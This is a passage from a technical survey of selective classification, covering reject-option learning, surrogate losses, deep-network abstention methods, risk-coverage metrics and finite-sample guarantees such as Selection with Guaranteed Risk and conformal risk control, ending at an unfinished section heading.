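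In the "Knows What It Knows" model, an adversary chooses both the true rule and every input. The learner must either answer correctly or reply "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer. The number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit. When the family F of candidate rules is finite and the labels have no noise, the enumeration algorithm answers if all surviving rules agree and otherwise replies "I don't know". The label that follows each such reply eliminates at least one rule, and the true rule always survives, so the algorithm replies "I don't know" at most |F| − 1 times.

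In their example, one of a bar's patrons starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times before it can predict every evening correctly. If it instead memorised the outcome for each possible group, it could have to say so 1,024 times.

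Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that the limit of |F| − 1 can't be lowered in general. With 1,000 possible cut-points, for example, an adversary can start at one end and choose inputs that each eliminate only one cut-point, which forces 999 "I don't know" replies. Random inputs would narrow the range much faster.

They also show that allowing a single mistake can greatly reduce the number of "I don't know" replies. Suppose a family has 10,000 rules. The learner follows the majority of the surviving rules when fewer than 100 dissent, and replies "I don't know" otherwise. Each such reply eliminates at least 100 rules, so the learner gives at most 100 of them before its mistake. The mistake eliminates the majority and leaves fewer than 100 rules, for which the enumeration algorithm needs at most 98 more "I don't know" replies. The learner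 therefore gives fewer than 200 in total, compared with up to 9,999 when no mistake is allowed, and a refined version needs only about 141.

Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020) study abstention when the training set is fixed but an adversary chooses the test inputs, or they come from a different source. Perfect selective classification still makes no errors in this setting, because that guarantee doesn't depend on where the test inputs come from, but its coverage guarantee no longer holds. In the cut-point example, an adversary who sends only inputs between 0.43 and 0.45 makes the learner abstain every time. The learner still abstains on only 2% of ordinary inputs, since the adversary can't change the training examples, so it makes sense to count abstentions on the two kinds of input separately. Goel and colleagues (2023) study a sequential version without a fixed training set,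 in which inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary inserts correctly labelled inputs among the ordinary ones.

The learner is guaranteed to be right only if the true rule still belongs to the family on unfamiliar inputs, and agreement among the rules can't show whether it does. Suppose the inputs are doses of a drug, and the learner assumes that the drug works at every dose above some cut-point. If it trains on doses between 0 and 1 and then receives a dose of 5, every cut-point that fits the training data gives the answer "works", so the learner gives that answer even though the dose may be poisonous.

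### When labels are noisy

A single false label can break the method. In the cut-point example, one "minus" at 0.9 among the plus examples leaves no cut-point that fits, so the version space is empty. A false label does more harm when it goes unnoticed. Suppose the true cut-point is 0.44, an example at 0.45 is falsely labeled "minus", and the next example is a correct "plus" at 0.47. Cut-points between 0.45 and 0.47 fit all the data, so the learner answers "minus" at 0.445 and is wrong. Rivest and Sloan say their procedure can be adapted to tolerate a little noise, but with a weaker guarantee.

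If the label is partly random even for a given input, as with the ambiguous pen stroke, avoiding every error would mean never answering such inputs. Li and colleagues handle one simple case, a biased coin, by having the learner estimate the probability of heads instead of predicting each toss. The learner needs 738 tosses to be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and it replies "I don't know" until then. They leave open what to do when the true rule lies outside the family.

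El-Yaniv and Wiener had already suggested a weaker goal in 2010, matching the best rule in the family wherever the learner answers. They pursued it a year later in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. The learner now keeps every rule whose training error is within a set margin of the lowest observed, and answers where all of these rules agree. The margin is wide enough that the best rule is almost certainly kept. Without noise, the best rule makes no errors, so the weaker goal is the same as the original one.

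Their coverage guarantee holds only if every rule with nearly the lowest error rate gives nearly the same answers as the best rule. Even in a favourable case, the guaranteed limit on abstention shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples, compared with twice as many in the noise-free cut-point example. The learner must also find the rule with the fewest training errors, which can take an impractical amount of computation.

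A learner that matches the best rule in its family can still have a high error rate. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the best cut-point disagrees with 10% of them, and so does a learner that matches it. More examples reduce the abstentions but not these errors. Errors also remain when the family is too simple, which Rabanser and Papernot count as a separate source of error from noise. Suppose the true label is "plus" only between 0.3 and 0.7. The best cut-point is 0.3, which is wrong on the 30% of inputs above 0.7. With enough examples, the learner answers nearly all of those inputs and gets every answer wrong.

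## Learning a reject rule from noisy data

When labels are partly random, a learner has to weigh errors against abstentions, as Chow's rule does, but with labelled examples instead of known probabilities. In 2006, Herbei and Wegkamp studied two ways to do this. The plug-in approach estimates P(y | x) from the examples and uses the estimates in Chow's rule as if they were exact. Empirical risk minimisation searches a family of rules that can abstain and picks the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples (1 for an error, d for an abstention), without estimating P(y | x).

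### Inputs near the cut-off

A plug-in rule can work well even if many of its estimates are poor, because only errors near the cut-off change a decision. Suppose there are two classes, d is well below 0.5, and every estimated chance of error is within ε of the true one. The plug-in rule and Chow's rule can then disagree only on inputs whose true chance of error is within ε of d. For those inputs, the expected costs of answering and abstaining differ by at most ε, so

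extra cost ≤ ε × (share of inputs whose chance of error is within ε of d).

In the earlier example of two overlapping normal classes with d = 0.1, 9.9% of inputs have a chance of error between 8% and 12%. Estimates of this chance that are accurate to 2 percentage points therefore add at most 0.02 × 0.099 = 0.002 to the average cost, which is 0.070 under Chow's rule. Estimates accurate to 1 point add at most 0.0005. Halving the estimation error cuts the bound to a quarter because it halves both the number of affected inputs and the most that each can add.

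Errors in the estimates increase the expected loss more when many inputs have a chance of error close to the cut-off. If 40% of inputs had a 12% chance of error, estimates 2 points too low would make the system answer all of them, adding 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 to the expected loss. If no input had a chance of error between 8% and 12%, the same estimates would add nothing.

Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, state this as a margin condition. Write p(x) for the probability of plus. The condition holds with exponent α if, for some constant C and every t > 0,

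P(|p(X) − d| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^α, and the same with 1 − d in place of d.

A larger α means fewer inputs near the two cut-offs. The normal classes have α = 1, since halving the interval halves the share of inputs inside it. In ordinary classification the only critical value is 1/2, where the predicted label changes.

### A loss that a computer can minimise

Empirical risk minimisation poses a computational problem. A learner can compute a score f(x), answer plus if f(x) > δ and minus if f(x) < −δ, and abstain in between. If the labels are coded as y = +1 and y = −1, then z = y · f(x) is positive when the score has the correct sign. The reject loss is 1 for z < −δ, d for z between −δ and δ, and 0 for z > δ.

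This loss changes in steps, so a small change to f usually leaves the total cost the same and gives an algorithm no indication of which direction would improve it. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, note that direct minimisation easily becomes infeasible because the loss is not convex. Any local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest value. The usual remedy is to minimise a convex substitute, called a surrogate loss.

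Support vector machines, a standard method for finding a boundary between two classes, use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). Bartlett and Wegkamp made it steeper on the wrong side:

φ(z) = 1 − a · z if z < 0

φ(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1

φ(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1, with a = (1 − d)/d.

At d = 0.5 the slope a is 1 and this is the ordinary hinge loss. At d = 0.1 it is 9. To see why this slope gives the right decisions, take an input whose probability of plus is p and a score s between 0 and 1. The label is plus with probability p, which gives a loss of 1 − s, and minus otherwise, which gives 1 + a · s. The expected loss is

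p · (1 − s) + (1 − p) · (1 + a · s) = 1 + s · (a · (1 − p) − p).

Raising s lowers this expected loss only if p > a · (1 − p). This means the odds of plus must exceed (1 − d)/d, or equivalently p > 1 − d. The best score is then 1, because beyond 1 the loss on a plus stays at zero while the loss on a minus keeps growing. By symmetry, the best score is −1 when p < d. Between these thresholds, the best score is 0, which means abstaining. With d = 0.1 and p = 0.8, for example, a score of 1 has an expected loss of 2 and a score of 0 has an expected loss of 1.

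A surrogate is consistent if bringing its expected value to the minimum also brings the expected reject loss to its minimum. Bartlett and Wegkamp prove this, and also bound the reject loss before the minimum is reached. With δ = 1/2,

excess reject loss ≤ 2d × excess surrogate loss,

where "excess" means the distance above the lowest possible value. At d = 0.1, a score whose surrogate loss is within 0.05 of the minimum has a reject loss within 0.01 of Chow's.

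They also show that the margin condition speeds up learning. For the smallest families of functions they consider, the part of the excess due to having only n examples shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). Reducing this part tenfold takes 100 times as many examples if nothing limits the number of inputs near the cut-offs (α = 0), and about 32 times as many if α = 1.

The method fixes the reject cost d before training because d sets the slope, so an operator who changes d has to train again. A plug-in estimate works with any reject cost, but it requires estimating probabilities that never affect a decision. As a compromise, *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) proposed a loss that concentrates on estimating probabilities near the two cut-offs.

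### When the predictor's own score is no guide

The consistency proof compares the learner with the best of all possible functions. In practice, a learner searches a limited family, such as straight lines, which may not include the best function. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in *Learning with Rejection* (2016) that a cut-off on the predictor's score can then be the wrong kind of reject rule.

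In a one-dimensional example similar to theirs, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Below 0.4, the label is plus or minus with equal probability. From 0.4 to 0.7 it is always minus, and above 0.7 it is always plus. The predictor answers plus when h(x) = x − θ is positive. The best choice is θ = 0.7, which is wrong on half of the inputs below 0.4, or 20% of all inputs.

If the system abstains when the score |x − 0.7| is below a cut-off, it first rejects the inputs around 0.7, where every answer is right. The inputs near 0 have the highest scores, but their labels are random. The selective risk therefore climbs from 20% to 50% as the cut-off rises. With a reject cost of 0.1, the best cut-off on this score rejects everything, for an average cost of 0.1. A separate rejector that abstains whenever x is below 0.4 makes no errors and has an average cost of 0.04.

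Choosing the predictor with rejection in mind helps somewhat. If θ = 0.35 and the system abstains within 0.35 of θ, it rejects every input up to 0.7 and answers the rest correctly, for a loss of 0.07. It still rejects all the inputs from 0.4 to 0.7, which the system with a separate rejector answers correctly.

Cortes and colleagues therefore learn two functions, a predictor h and a rejector r, each from its own family. The system abstains when r(x) ≤ 0. Their main surrogate, written with this report's d for the reject cost, is

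max(1 + ½ · (r(x) − y · h(x)), d · (1 − r(x)/(1 − 2d)), 0).

The first term is large when the rejector accepts a wrong answer, and the second is large when the rejector's score is low. They prove that minimising this surrogate over all possible pairs of functions leads to the same decisions as Chow's rule. The drawback of this freedom is that their bound on the gap between training loss and future loss grows with the size of both families.

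Cortes and colleagues compared this method with Bartlett and Wegkamp's on seven small public data sets at d = 0.25. The table shows four of them. They report errors as a share of all inputs, so the last two columns show their averages divided by coverage.

| Data set | Reject loss: score cut-off | Reject loss: separate rejector | Rejected: score cut-off | Rejected: separate rejector | Selective risk: score cut-off | Selective risk: separate rejector |
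|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9% | 5% | 15% | 3% |
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 19% | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 88% | 44% | 34% | 18% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 40% | 98% | 23% | 15% |

On the first two data sets, the separate rejector made fewer errors and rejected less. Its reject loss was significantly lower on five of the seven data sets, all except liver and one other. Always abstaining would give a reject loss of 0.25 here. Neither method did much better than that on liver, and the score cut-off did slightly worse than 0.25 on haberman.

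The argument applies to predictors too simple to represent the true probabilities. A predictor that could output 0.5 for every input below 0.4 would need no separate rejector, because Chow's rule would reject exactly those inputs.

### More than two classes

Extending the separate rejector to several classes proved difficult. Ni and colleagues (2019) left open whether any consistent surrogate for it exists. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) instead added "abstain" to the list of labels. The learner computes a score for each label and abstains when the score for "abstain" is the highest. They gave a consistent surrogate based on cross-entropy, the loss that most neural network classifiers already use.

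*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) answered Ni and colleagues' question by constructing consistent surrogates for the separate rejector. It also gives an example where the extra label fails. Points are spread evenly over a disc that is divided by a line. On one side, both labels are equally likely, and on the other, a second line separates the two classes perfectly. A predictor and a rejector that each use one straight line solve this exactly. With an extra label and linear scores, the two classes have scores f₁(x) and −f₁(x), and "abstain" has its own score f₂(x). The system abstains where f₂(x) ≥ |f₁(x)|, which is a wedge between two lines and so can't match a region on one side of a single line. More flexible scores remove the problem, so the example matters less for neural networks than for linear models.

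Mao and colleagues also use a stronger notion of consistency. Their bounds compare a learned predictor and rejector with the best pair in the families searched, apart from a correction term that disappears when the families contain every function. The bounds cover two-stage training too, which keeps the predictor fixed and trains only the rejector. This is useful when the predictor took days to train. In their tests on three datasets of small images, the two-stage method consistently outperformed the extra-label methods, while training both parts together performed comparably to them.

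Franc and colleagues also start from a fixed classifier, but learn a score that ranks its answers by risk. One of their two methods trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each input, and the other minimises a smooth approximation of the area under the risk-coverage curve. They prove that both recover the correct ranking given enough data and a flexible enough model.

Rejected inputs often go to a person or a larger model, whose accuracy also varies from input to input. Learning to defer takes this into account. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats abstention as the special case of one expert with a constant cost. Suppose a classifier is right with probability 0.70 on one scan and 0.85 on another, while a radiologist is right with probability 0.60 on the first and 0.99 on the second. A cut-off on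 the classifier's confidence would defer the first scan before the second. But the system should keep the first, where the radiologist is more likely to be wrong than the classifier, and defer the second if the radiologist's time costs less than 0.14 on the scale where an error costs 1. Training such a system requires data on the expert's performance. The loss is again staircase-shaped, so Mao develops consistent surrogates for deferral too, including some for choosing among several experts.

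### Building abstention into a deep network

Two methods from 2019 train a deep network to abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv's SelectiveNet has an output that predicts the label and another, the selection head, that gives a number between 0 and 1 for whether to answer. The operator chooses a target coverage c. On each batch of training images, the network minimises

selective risk + λ · max(0, c − coverage)²,

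where coverage is the average output of the selection head, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With a target of 80% and a coverage of 70%, the penalty is 0.01 · λ. Because the selection head gives fractions during training, the loss changes smoothly and the network can follow its slope. A further output, used only in training, predicts the label of every image, so that the shared layers also learn from images that the selection head passes over.

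Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, instead add one output to an ordinary classifier. They compare the network to a gambler who can spread money over the horses in a race or keep some of it back. If p_y is the share placed on the correct label, p₀ the share held in reserve and o the payoff for a winning bet, the loss is

−log(p_y + p₀/o).

The reserve, p₀, limits the network's loss when its bets are wrong, and a higher payoff leads the network to reserve less. At test time, the system abstains on inputs with a large p₀.

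The best reserve can be calculated when the true probabilities are known. Let m be the probability of the most likely label and suppose the other labels are each too unlikely to be worth a bet. As long as m exceeds 1/o, the loss is lowest at

p₀ = o · (1 − m)/(o − 1).

With ten labels, a payoff of 2.2 and the remaining probability spread evenly, the reserve is 0.18 when the largest class probability, m, is 0.9, and 0.73 when m is 0.6. The reserve is proportional to 1 − m, the chance of error in Chow's rule. In this idealised case, ranking inputs by the reserve gives the same order as ranking them by m, so any advantage of the extra output must come from how real networks differ from this ideal.

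*Towards Better Selective Classification* (Feng et al., 2022) argues that methods that learn a selection rule perform well because they train a better classifier, and that ranking the same network's answers by its ordinary class scores works better than using the learned rule. Testing this claim across many cut-offs requires a way to compare entire risk-coverage curves.

### One number for the whole curve

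The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverages. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen at random. Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. They propose the area under the generalized risk curve (AUGRC), which averages the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly.

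The difference shows up in how much a single error adds. Rank N answers from the highest score to the lowest. An error at rank k stays among the given answers from the k-th cut-off onward. It adds 1/t to the selective risk when t answers are given, but always 1/N to the generalized risk. Its contributions are therefore

to AURC: (1/N) · (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N)

to AUGRC: (N − k + 1)/N².

The ten answers in the first section had errors at ranks 4, 8 and 10. These errors add 0.110, 0.034 and 0.010 to AURC, for a total of 0.153, so the most confident error, at rank 4, accounts for over 70% of the total. They add 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01 to AUGRC, for a total of 0.11. With a thousand answers, an error at the top rank adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one at the middle rank, and about twice as much to AUGRC.

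For large samples, Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)².

Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers it. AURC lacks this property, and they found an example on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The Deep Gamblers reserve had both higher accuracy and a better ranking than a score based on randomly switching off units, yet its AURC was worse. Four very confident errors, out of 446, caused most of the difference. The photographs that produced the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test labels.

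The choice of measure often affects which method appears best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which three scores ranked highest on five of the six.

Still, AURC's emphasis on confident errors suits an operator who plans to answer only the safest few percent of inputs. Failures at such low coverage barely affect AUGRC, because generalized risk is small whenever a system rarely answers. An operator who already knows the intended coverage should compare selective risks at that coverage, as Traub and colleagues recommend for specific applications.

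Their benchmark also allows a partial test of Feng and colleagues' claim. It includes networks trained with the Deep Gamblers loss and ranks their answers either by the reserve or by the entropy of the class scores, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the labels. The table gives AUGRC multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better, and a value of 50 means that, averaged over the cut-offs, the system answers 5% of all inputs wrongly.

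| Test images | Ordinary training, largest class score | Deep Gamblers, reserve | Deep Gamblers, entropy of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS (everyday objects) | 6.86 | 9.39 | 6.33 |
| CAMELYON-17 (tissue) | 8.13 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 54.6 | 64.3 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 4.93 | 4.40 | 4.09 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.44 | 4.09 | 3.41 |

The class scores beat the reserve on four of these data sets and tied on CAMELYON-17. On the sixth data set, photographs from wildlife cameras, entropy ranked eighth of the 13 scores and the reserve twelfth. The Deep Gamblers training itself seems to have helped in some cases, since entropy under that training beat the ordinary baseline clearly on three data sets and slightly on SVHN. Both findings support Feng and colleagues. However, Traub and colleagues tuned the payoff separately for each score, so the two Deep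 Gamblers columns can come from differently trained networks. The benchmark also doesn't include SelectiveNet.

The reserve did better on some unfamiliar inputs. When the test for the house-number classifier also included photographs of objects and animals, the reserve had a lower AUGRC (46 to 47) than entropy (48 to 49) for all three sources of photographs. A learned abstain output may therefore be more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs than ambiguous ones, although the ordinary classifier's largest raw output, before conversion into probabilities, did as well as the reserve on these images.

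## Guaranteeing an error rate from held-out data

A learned selection rule ranks answers and provides a cut-off, but it does not guarantee an error rate on new inputs. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv took a trained network as given, however poor its probabilities, and used labelled examples from outside its training data to choose a cut-off with a provable limit on selective risk. Their method limits only the average error over all answered inputs, whereas Chow's rule limits the chance of error for each answer.

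### A bound from counting errors

Suppose an operator fixes a cut-off in advance, and the system then answers 300 calibration cases without an error. If the true selective risk were b, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at b = 1% and lower for any larger b. An operator who claims a risk "below 1%" after every such run will therefore make a false claim for fewer than 5% of calibration sets, which is what 95% confidence means here. The calculation assumes that the calibration cases and future inputs are independent draws from the same source.

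When there are errors, the same reasoning uses the binomial distribution. If k of n accepted cases are wrong, the upper limit b on the selective risk solves

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to j = k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, and δ is the permitted chance of a false claim. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors. To support "below 1%" at 95% confidence, an operator needs 299 accepted cases with no errors, 473 with one, or 628 with two. Geifman and El-Yaniv stress that no numerical bound can be tighter in this setting. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that works for any bounded loss, gives a limit of 7.1% for zero errors in 300 cases.

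Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, uses this bound to search for a cut-off:

1. Sort the n calibration examples by confidence score.
2. Set the cut-off at the middle of the list and count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
3. Compute the binomial bound with δ/k in place of δ, where k is log₂ n rounded up, the number of cut-offs the search will try.
4. If the bound is below the target, move halfway towards the lower scores to gain coverage. Otherwise, move halfway towards the higher ones.
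5. After k rounds, return the last cut-off and its bound.

Step 3 divides δ because each extra test is another chance for a cut-off to pass by luck. With 5,000 examples the search tries 13 cut-offs, so at δ = 5% each test is allowed a 0.38% chance of failure. Showing that the error rate is below 1% then takes 554 error-free answers, instead of the 299 needed for a single test.

The published proof sketch treats each cut-off as if it were fixed before anyone looked at the labels. In a binary search, however, the second cut-off depends on the result at the first, so dividing by 13 does not strictly account for the search. Allowing for all 5,000 cut-offs it could reach would raise the requirement to about 1,150 error-free answers. Testing cut-offs in a fixed order requires fewer, and Learn then Test, described below, does this.

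Geifman and El-Yaniv split the ImageNet validation photographs into two halves of about 25,000, one for choosing the cut-off and one for testing it, and set δ to 0.1%. The table shows their results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. "Five guesses" means an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's top five.

| Target | Coverage, one guess | Selective risk, one guess | Coverage, five guesses | Selective risk, five guesses |
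|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not reported | not reported | 38% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 26% | 1.6% | 59% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 49% | 4.7% | 88% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 65% | 9.9% | not reported | not reported |

The error rates are close to their targets, so using the bound loses little coverage at this sample size. None of the 38 selective classifiers, built across three data sets and two kinds of network, exceeded its bound on the test half. But the classifiers for each data set shared images, so these results amount to far fewer than 38 independent checks.

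The guarantee holds no matter how badly the score ranks answers, but a poor score reduces coverage and can leave the final bound far from the target. An operator should therefore check the bound that the algorithm returns before relying on the cut-off.

### Average and high-probability guarantees

Selection with Guaranteed Risk gives a high-probability guarantee, meaning that the selective risk is below the target for all but a share δ of possible calibration sets. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of labels that should contain the true one. Its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

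With 99 calibration examples and a target error rate of 10%, a common version scores how badly each example's true label fits, for instance as 1 minus the network's output for that label, and finds the 90th smallest score. For a new input, it returns every label whose score is no larger than that. If the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the score of the new example's true label is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The returned set therefore contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%.

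A system could abstain whenever the set contains more than one label, but the 90% refers to all inputs. If half of the inputs receive a single label and every miss falls among them, 20% of its answers are wrong.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missing labels to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ measure caution, R̂(λ) be the average loss on n calibration examples, B the largest possible loss and a the target. The procedure picks the smallest λ for which

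n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ a.

For abstention, λ is the cut-off and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, use this loss for a system that turns questions into database queries. If W is the number of wrong answers that the system gives on the calibration set, the condition becomes

(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ a.

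The procedure controls generalized risk, which is the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer, but not selective risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. With 999 examples and a 5% target, it picks the lowest cut-off that lets through at most 49 wrong answers. If the system then answers half of its inputs, about 10% of its answers may be wrong.

The proof adds the new case to the calibration set. Suppose someone chose the lowest cut-off at which at most a fraction a of all n + 1 cases are answered wrongly. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is answered wrongly is at most a. The operator doesn't know the new case's label and counts it as wrong, which is where the "+ 1" comes from. This can only raise the cut-off, which can't add wrong answers.

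*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this average runs over both the calibration data and the new case, so the error rate after any one calibration can differ from it. In an experiment on finding polyps in images of the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% target for the average share of a polyp's pixels that the system misses and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average result was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of the variation between splits comes from testing on only 781 images.

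Neither type of guarantee implies the other at the same target. An average risk of 5% is possible even if half of the calibration sets lead to a risk of 1% and the other half to 9%. An operator who calibrates once and keeps the cut-off could therefore have a 9% risk. A high-probability guarantee keeps the risk at or below the target a for all but at most a share δ of calibration sets, but doesn't limit the risk for the rest. If no loss exceeds 1, this implies an average risk of at most a + δ.

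*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had earlier given a general recipe for high-probability guarantees. For every cut-off on a list, the operator tests the hypothesis that its risk is above the target. Each test produces a p-value. When answers are graded right or wrong, this can be the probability of seeing no more than the observed number of errors if the risk were equal to the target. The operator accepts only cut-offs whose p-values are small enough after correcting for the number of tests. Comparing each p-value with δ divided by the number of cut-offs is always valid but overly strict.

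Fixed sequence testing doesn't divide δ among the cut-offs. The operator tests them from strict to lenient, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. A false claim can occur only if the first cut-off whose true risk is above the target passes its test. The calibration labels don't affect which cut-off that is, so the chance of a false claim is at most δ. The sequence has to start at a cut-off that accepts enough cases, because with fewer than 299, even zero errors can't support a claim of "below 1%" at 95% confidence.

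| Method | What it limits | Guarantee | Must the loss never rise with caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with Guaranteed Risk | Selective risk | High-probability | No |
| Conformal prediction | Share of inputs whose true label is missing from the set | Average | Yes |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss over all inputs | Average | Yes |
| Learn then Test | Any risk that has a valid test | High-probability | No |

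Researchers have since adapted these tools to generated text, where it is harder to define an error.

### Why selective risk is awkward

Selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. Both change with the cut-off, so a stricter cut-off can raise the risk. Among the ten answers in the first section, the risk was 14.3% with seven answers and 25% with four. A search for the lowest cut-off with an observed risk of at most 15% would choose the one that gives seven answers. On a calibration set, such dips in risk are partly due to chance, and a search tends to pick the dip that chance has lowered most. The proof of conformal risk control also fails, because it requires that the risk never rise as the cut-off gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this monotone condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever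 the target.

A standard device turns the ratio into an ordinary average. Give each input a value of 0 if the system abstains, −a if it answers correctly and 1 − a if it answers wrongly. The average of these values is φ · (R − a), which is at most zero exactly when the selective risk R is at most a. With a = 15%, one error in seven answers gives a sum of 0.85 − 6 × 0.15 = −0.05, which meets the target, while one error in six gives 0.85 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.10, which does not. Raising the cut-off can still increase the average, because each correct answer dropped adds a to the sum.

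One general fix from the 2022 paper replaces each example's loss with the worst value it takes at the current cut-off or any stricter one. This makes the loss monotone and keeps the finite-sample guarantee, but it is useless for selective risk. A right answer has a loss of −a while the system gives it and 0 once the cut-off excludes it, so its worst value is 0. Right answers then can't offset wrong ones, and no cut-off with any errors can pass.

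A milder fix takes the worst value of the average loss rather than of each example's loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of unlimited calibration data.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead allows the risk to exceed the target a by a small amount. For a finite list of settings, the average risk is at most a + ε plus the probability that some setting with a true risk above a + ε looks acceptable on the calibration data. With 100 settings, 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the total excess at about 2.5 percentage points, which is half of a 5% target.

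High-probability methods avoid the difficulty by testing each cut-off separately. For a fixed cut-off, the accepted calibration cases are a random sample of the inputs that the system would answer, so the binomial bound applies to them regardless of the risk at other cut-offs.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, add a minimum coverage, which rules out systems that meet the target by hardly ever answering. For each setting on a finite list, their procedure computes three limits:

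- an upper limit on the average of the values defined above, which must be at most zero
- a lower limit on coverage, which must reach a chosen floor
- a lower limit on utility, the value of the answers given minus the cost of abstaining.

The procedure returns the qualifying setting with the highest limit on utility, or "infeasible" if none qualifies. All the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires at least 32 · ln(32M/δ)/π calibration examples, where M is the number of settings and π is the coverage floor. With 35 settings and δ = 5%, this is about 640 examples for a coverage floor of 50% and about 32,000 for 1%.

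Their first limit uses the observed variance of the values. A method that uses only the range has an error margin proportional to 1/√n. Converting that margin to selective risk means dividing it by the coverage, which multiplies it by 100 when coverage is 1%. But at that coverage 99% of the values are zero, so their variance is small, and using it reduces the factor to about 10.

The procedure found a feasible setting in 150 of 480 simulation runs, and none of these settings broke the risk target. By the binomial bound, this supports a violation rate below 2%, within the permitted 10%. On one collection of photographs, the certificate gave 22 percentage points more coverage than a method based on Hoeffding's inequality. On another, which had too few examples for the proof to apply, its coverage was 4 points lower than that method's.

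When answers are graded right or wrong, the exact binomial bound can be much tighter than the variance-based limit. With 33,000 calibration examples, 35 settings, δ = 5% and a 5% target, the binomial bound with δ divided by 35 certifies the risk after 128 error-free answers, while the variance-based limit needs just over 600. However, the variance-based limit handles partial credit and certifies coverage and utility at the same time.

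### The least a system must abstain

Every method in this family pays a minimum price in coverage. Let m be the error rate when the system answers everything and a the target for selective risk. The answered inputs contribute at most a · φ to the total error rate. The others make up a share 1 − φ of all inputs, and at worst the system would have answered all of them wrongly. Therefore

m ≤ a · φ + (1 − φ), which rearranges to 1 − φ ≥ (m − a)/(1 − a).

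For m = 30% and a = 5%, the system must abstain on at least 0.25/0.95 ≈ 26% of inputs. Only a perfect selector, which never withholds a right answer, can achieve this minimum. Out of 1,000 inputs, it would withhold 264 of the 300 wrong answers and give the other 736 answers, of which 36 are wrong.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) recommends computing this floor before calibrating. When marking names in news text, a language model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 42%, so a 10% target would require abstaining on at least 35.6% of inputs. A model with 72 billion parameters had a loss of 24% and a floor of 15.6%. If the loss on any one input cannot exceed some M below 1, M replaces the 1 in the denominator and the floor rises, because each abstention removes less loss.

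Real systems abstain far more often than a perfect selector would. In the ImageNet experiment with one guess, ResNet-50 answered 96% of the images at the loosest target, with a selective risk of 24.5%, so it errs on at least 23.6% of all images. A perfect selector would therefore have to abstain on at least 20% of the images to meet a 5% target, but the actual system abstained on 51%.

Better training would close only part of this gap. In the example with two overlapping normal classes, Chow's rule rejected 52% of inputs to reach a selective risk of 3.7%, and no rule based on those inputs can reach that risk by rejecting fewer. A perfect selector would reject only 13%, but it would have to know which answers to ambiguous inputs are wrong, and the inputs don't contain that information.

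### When future inputs differ from the calibration set

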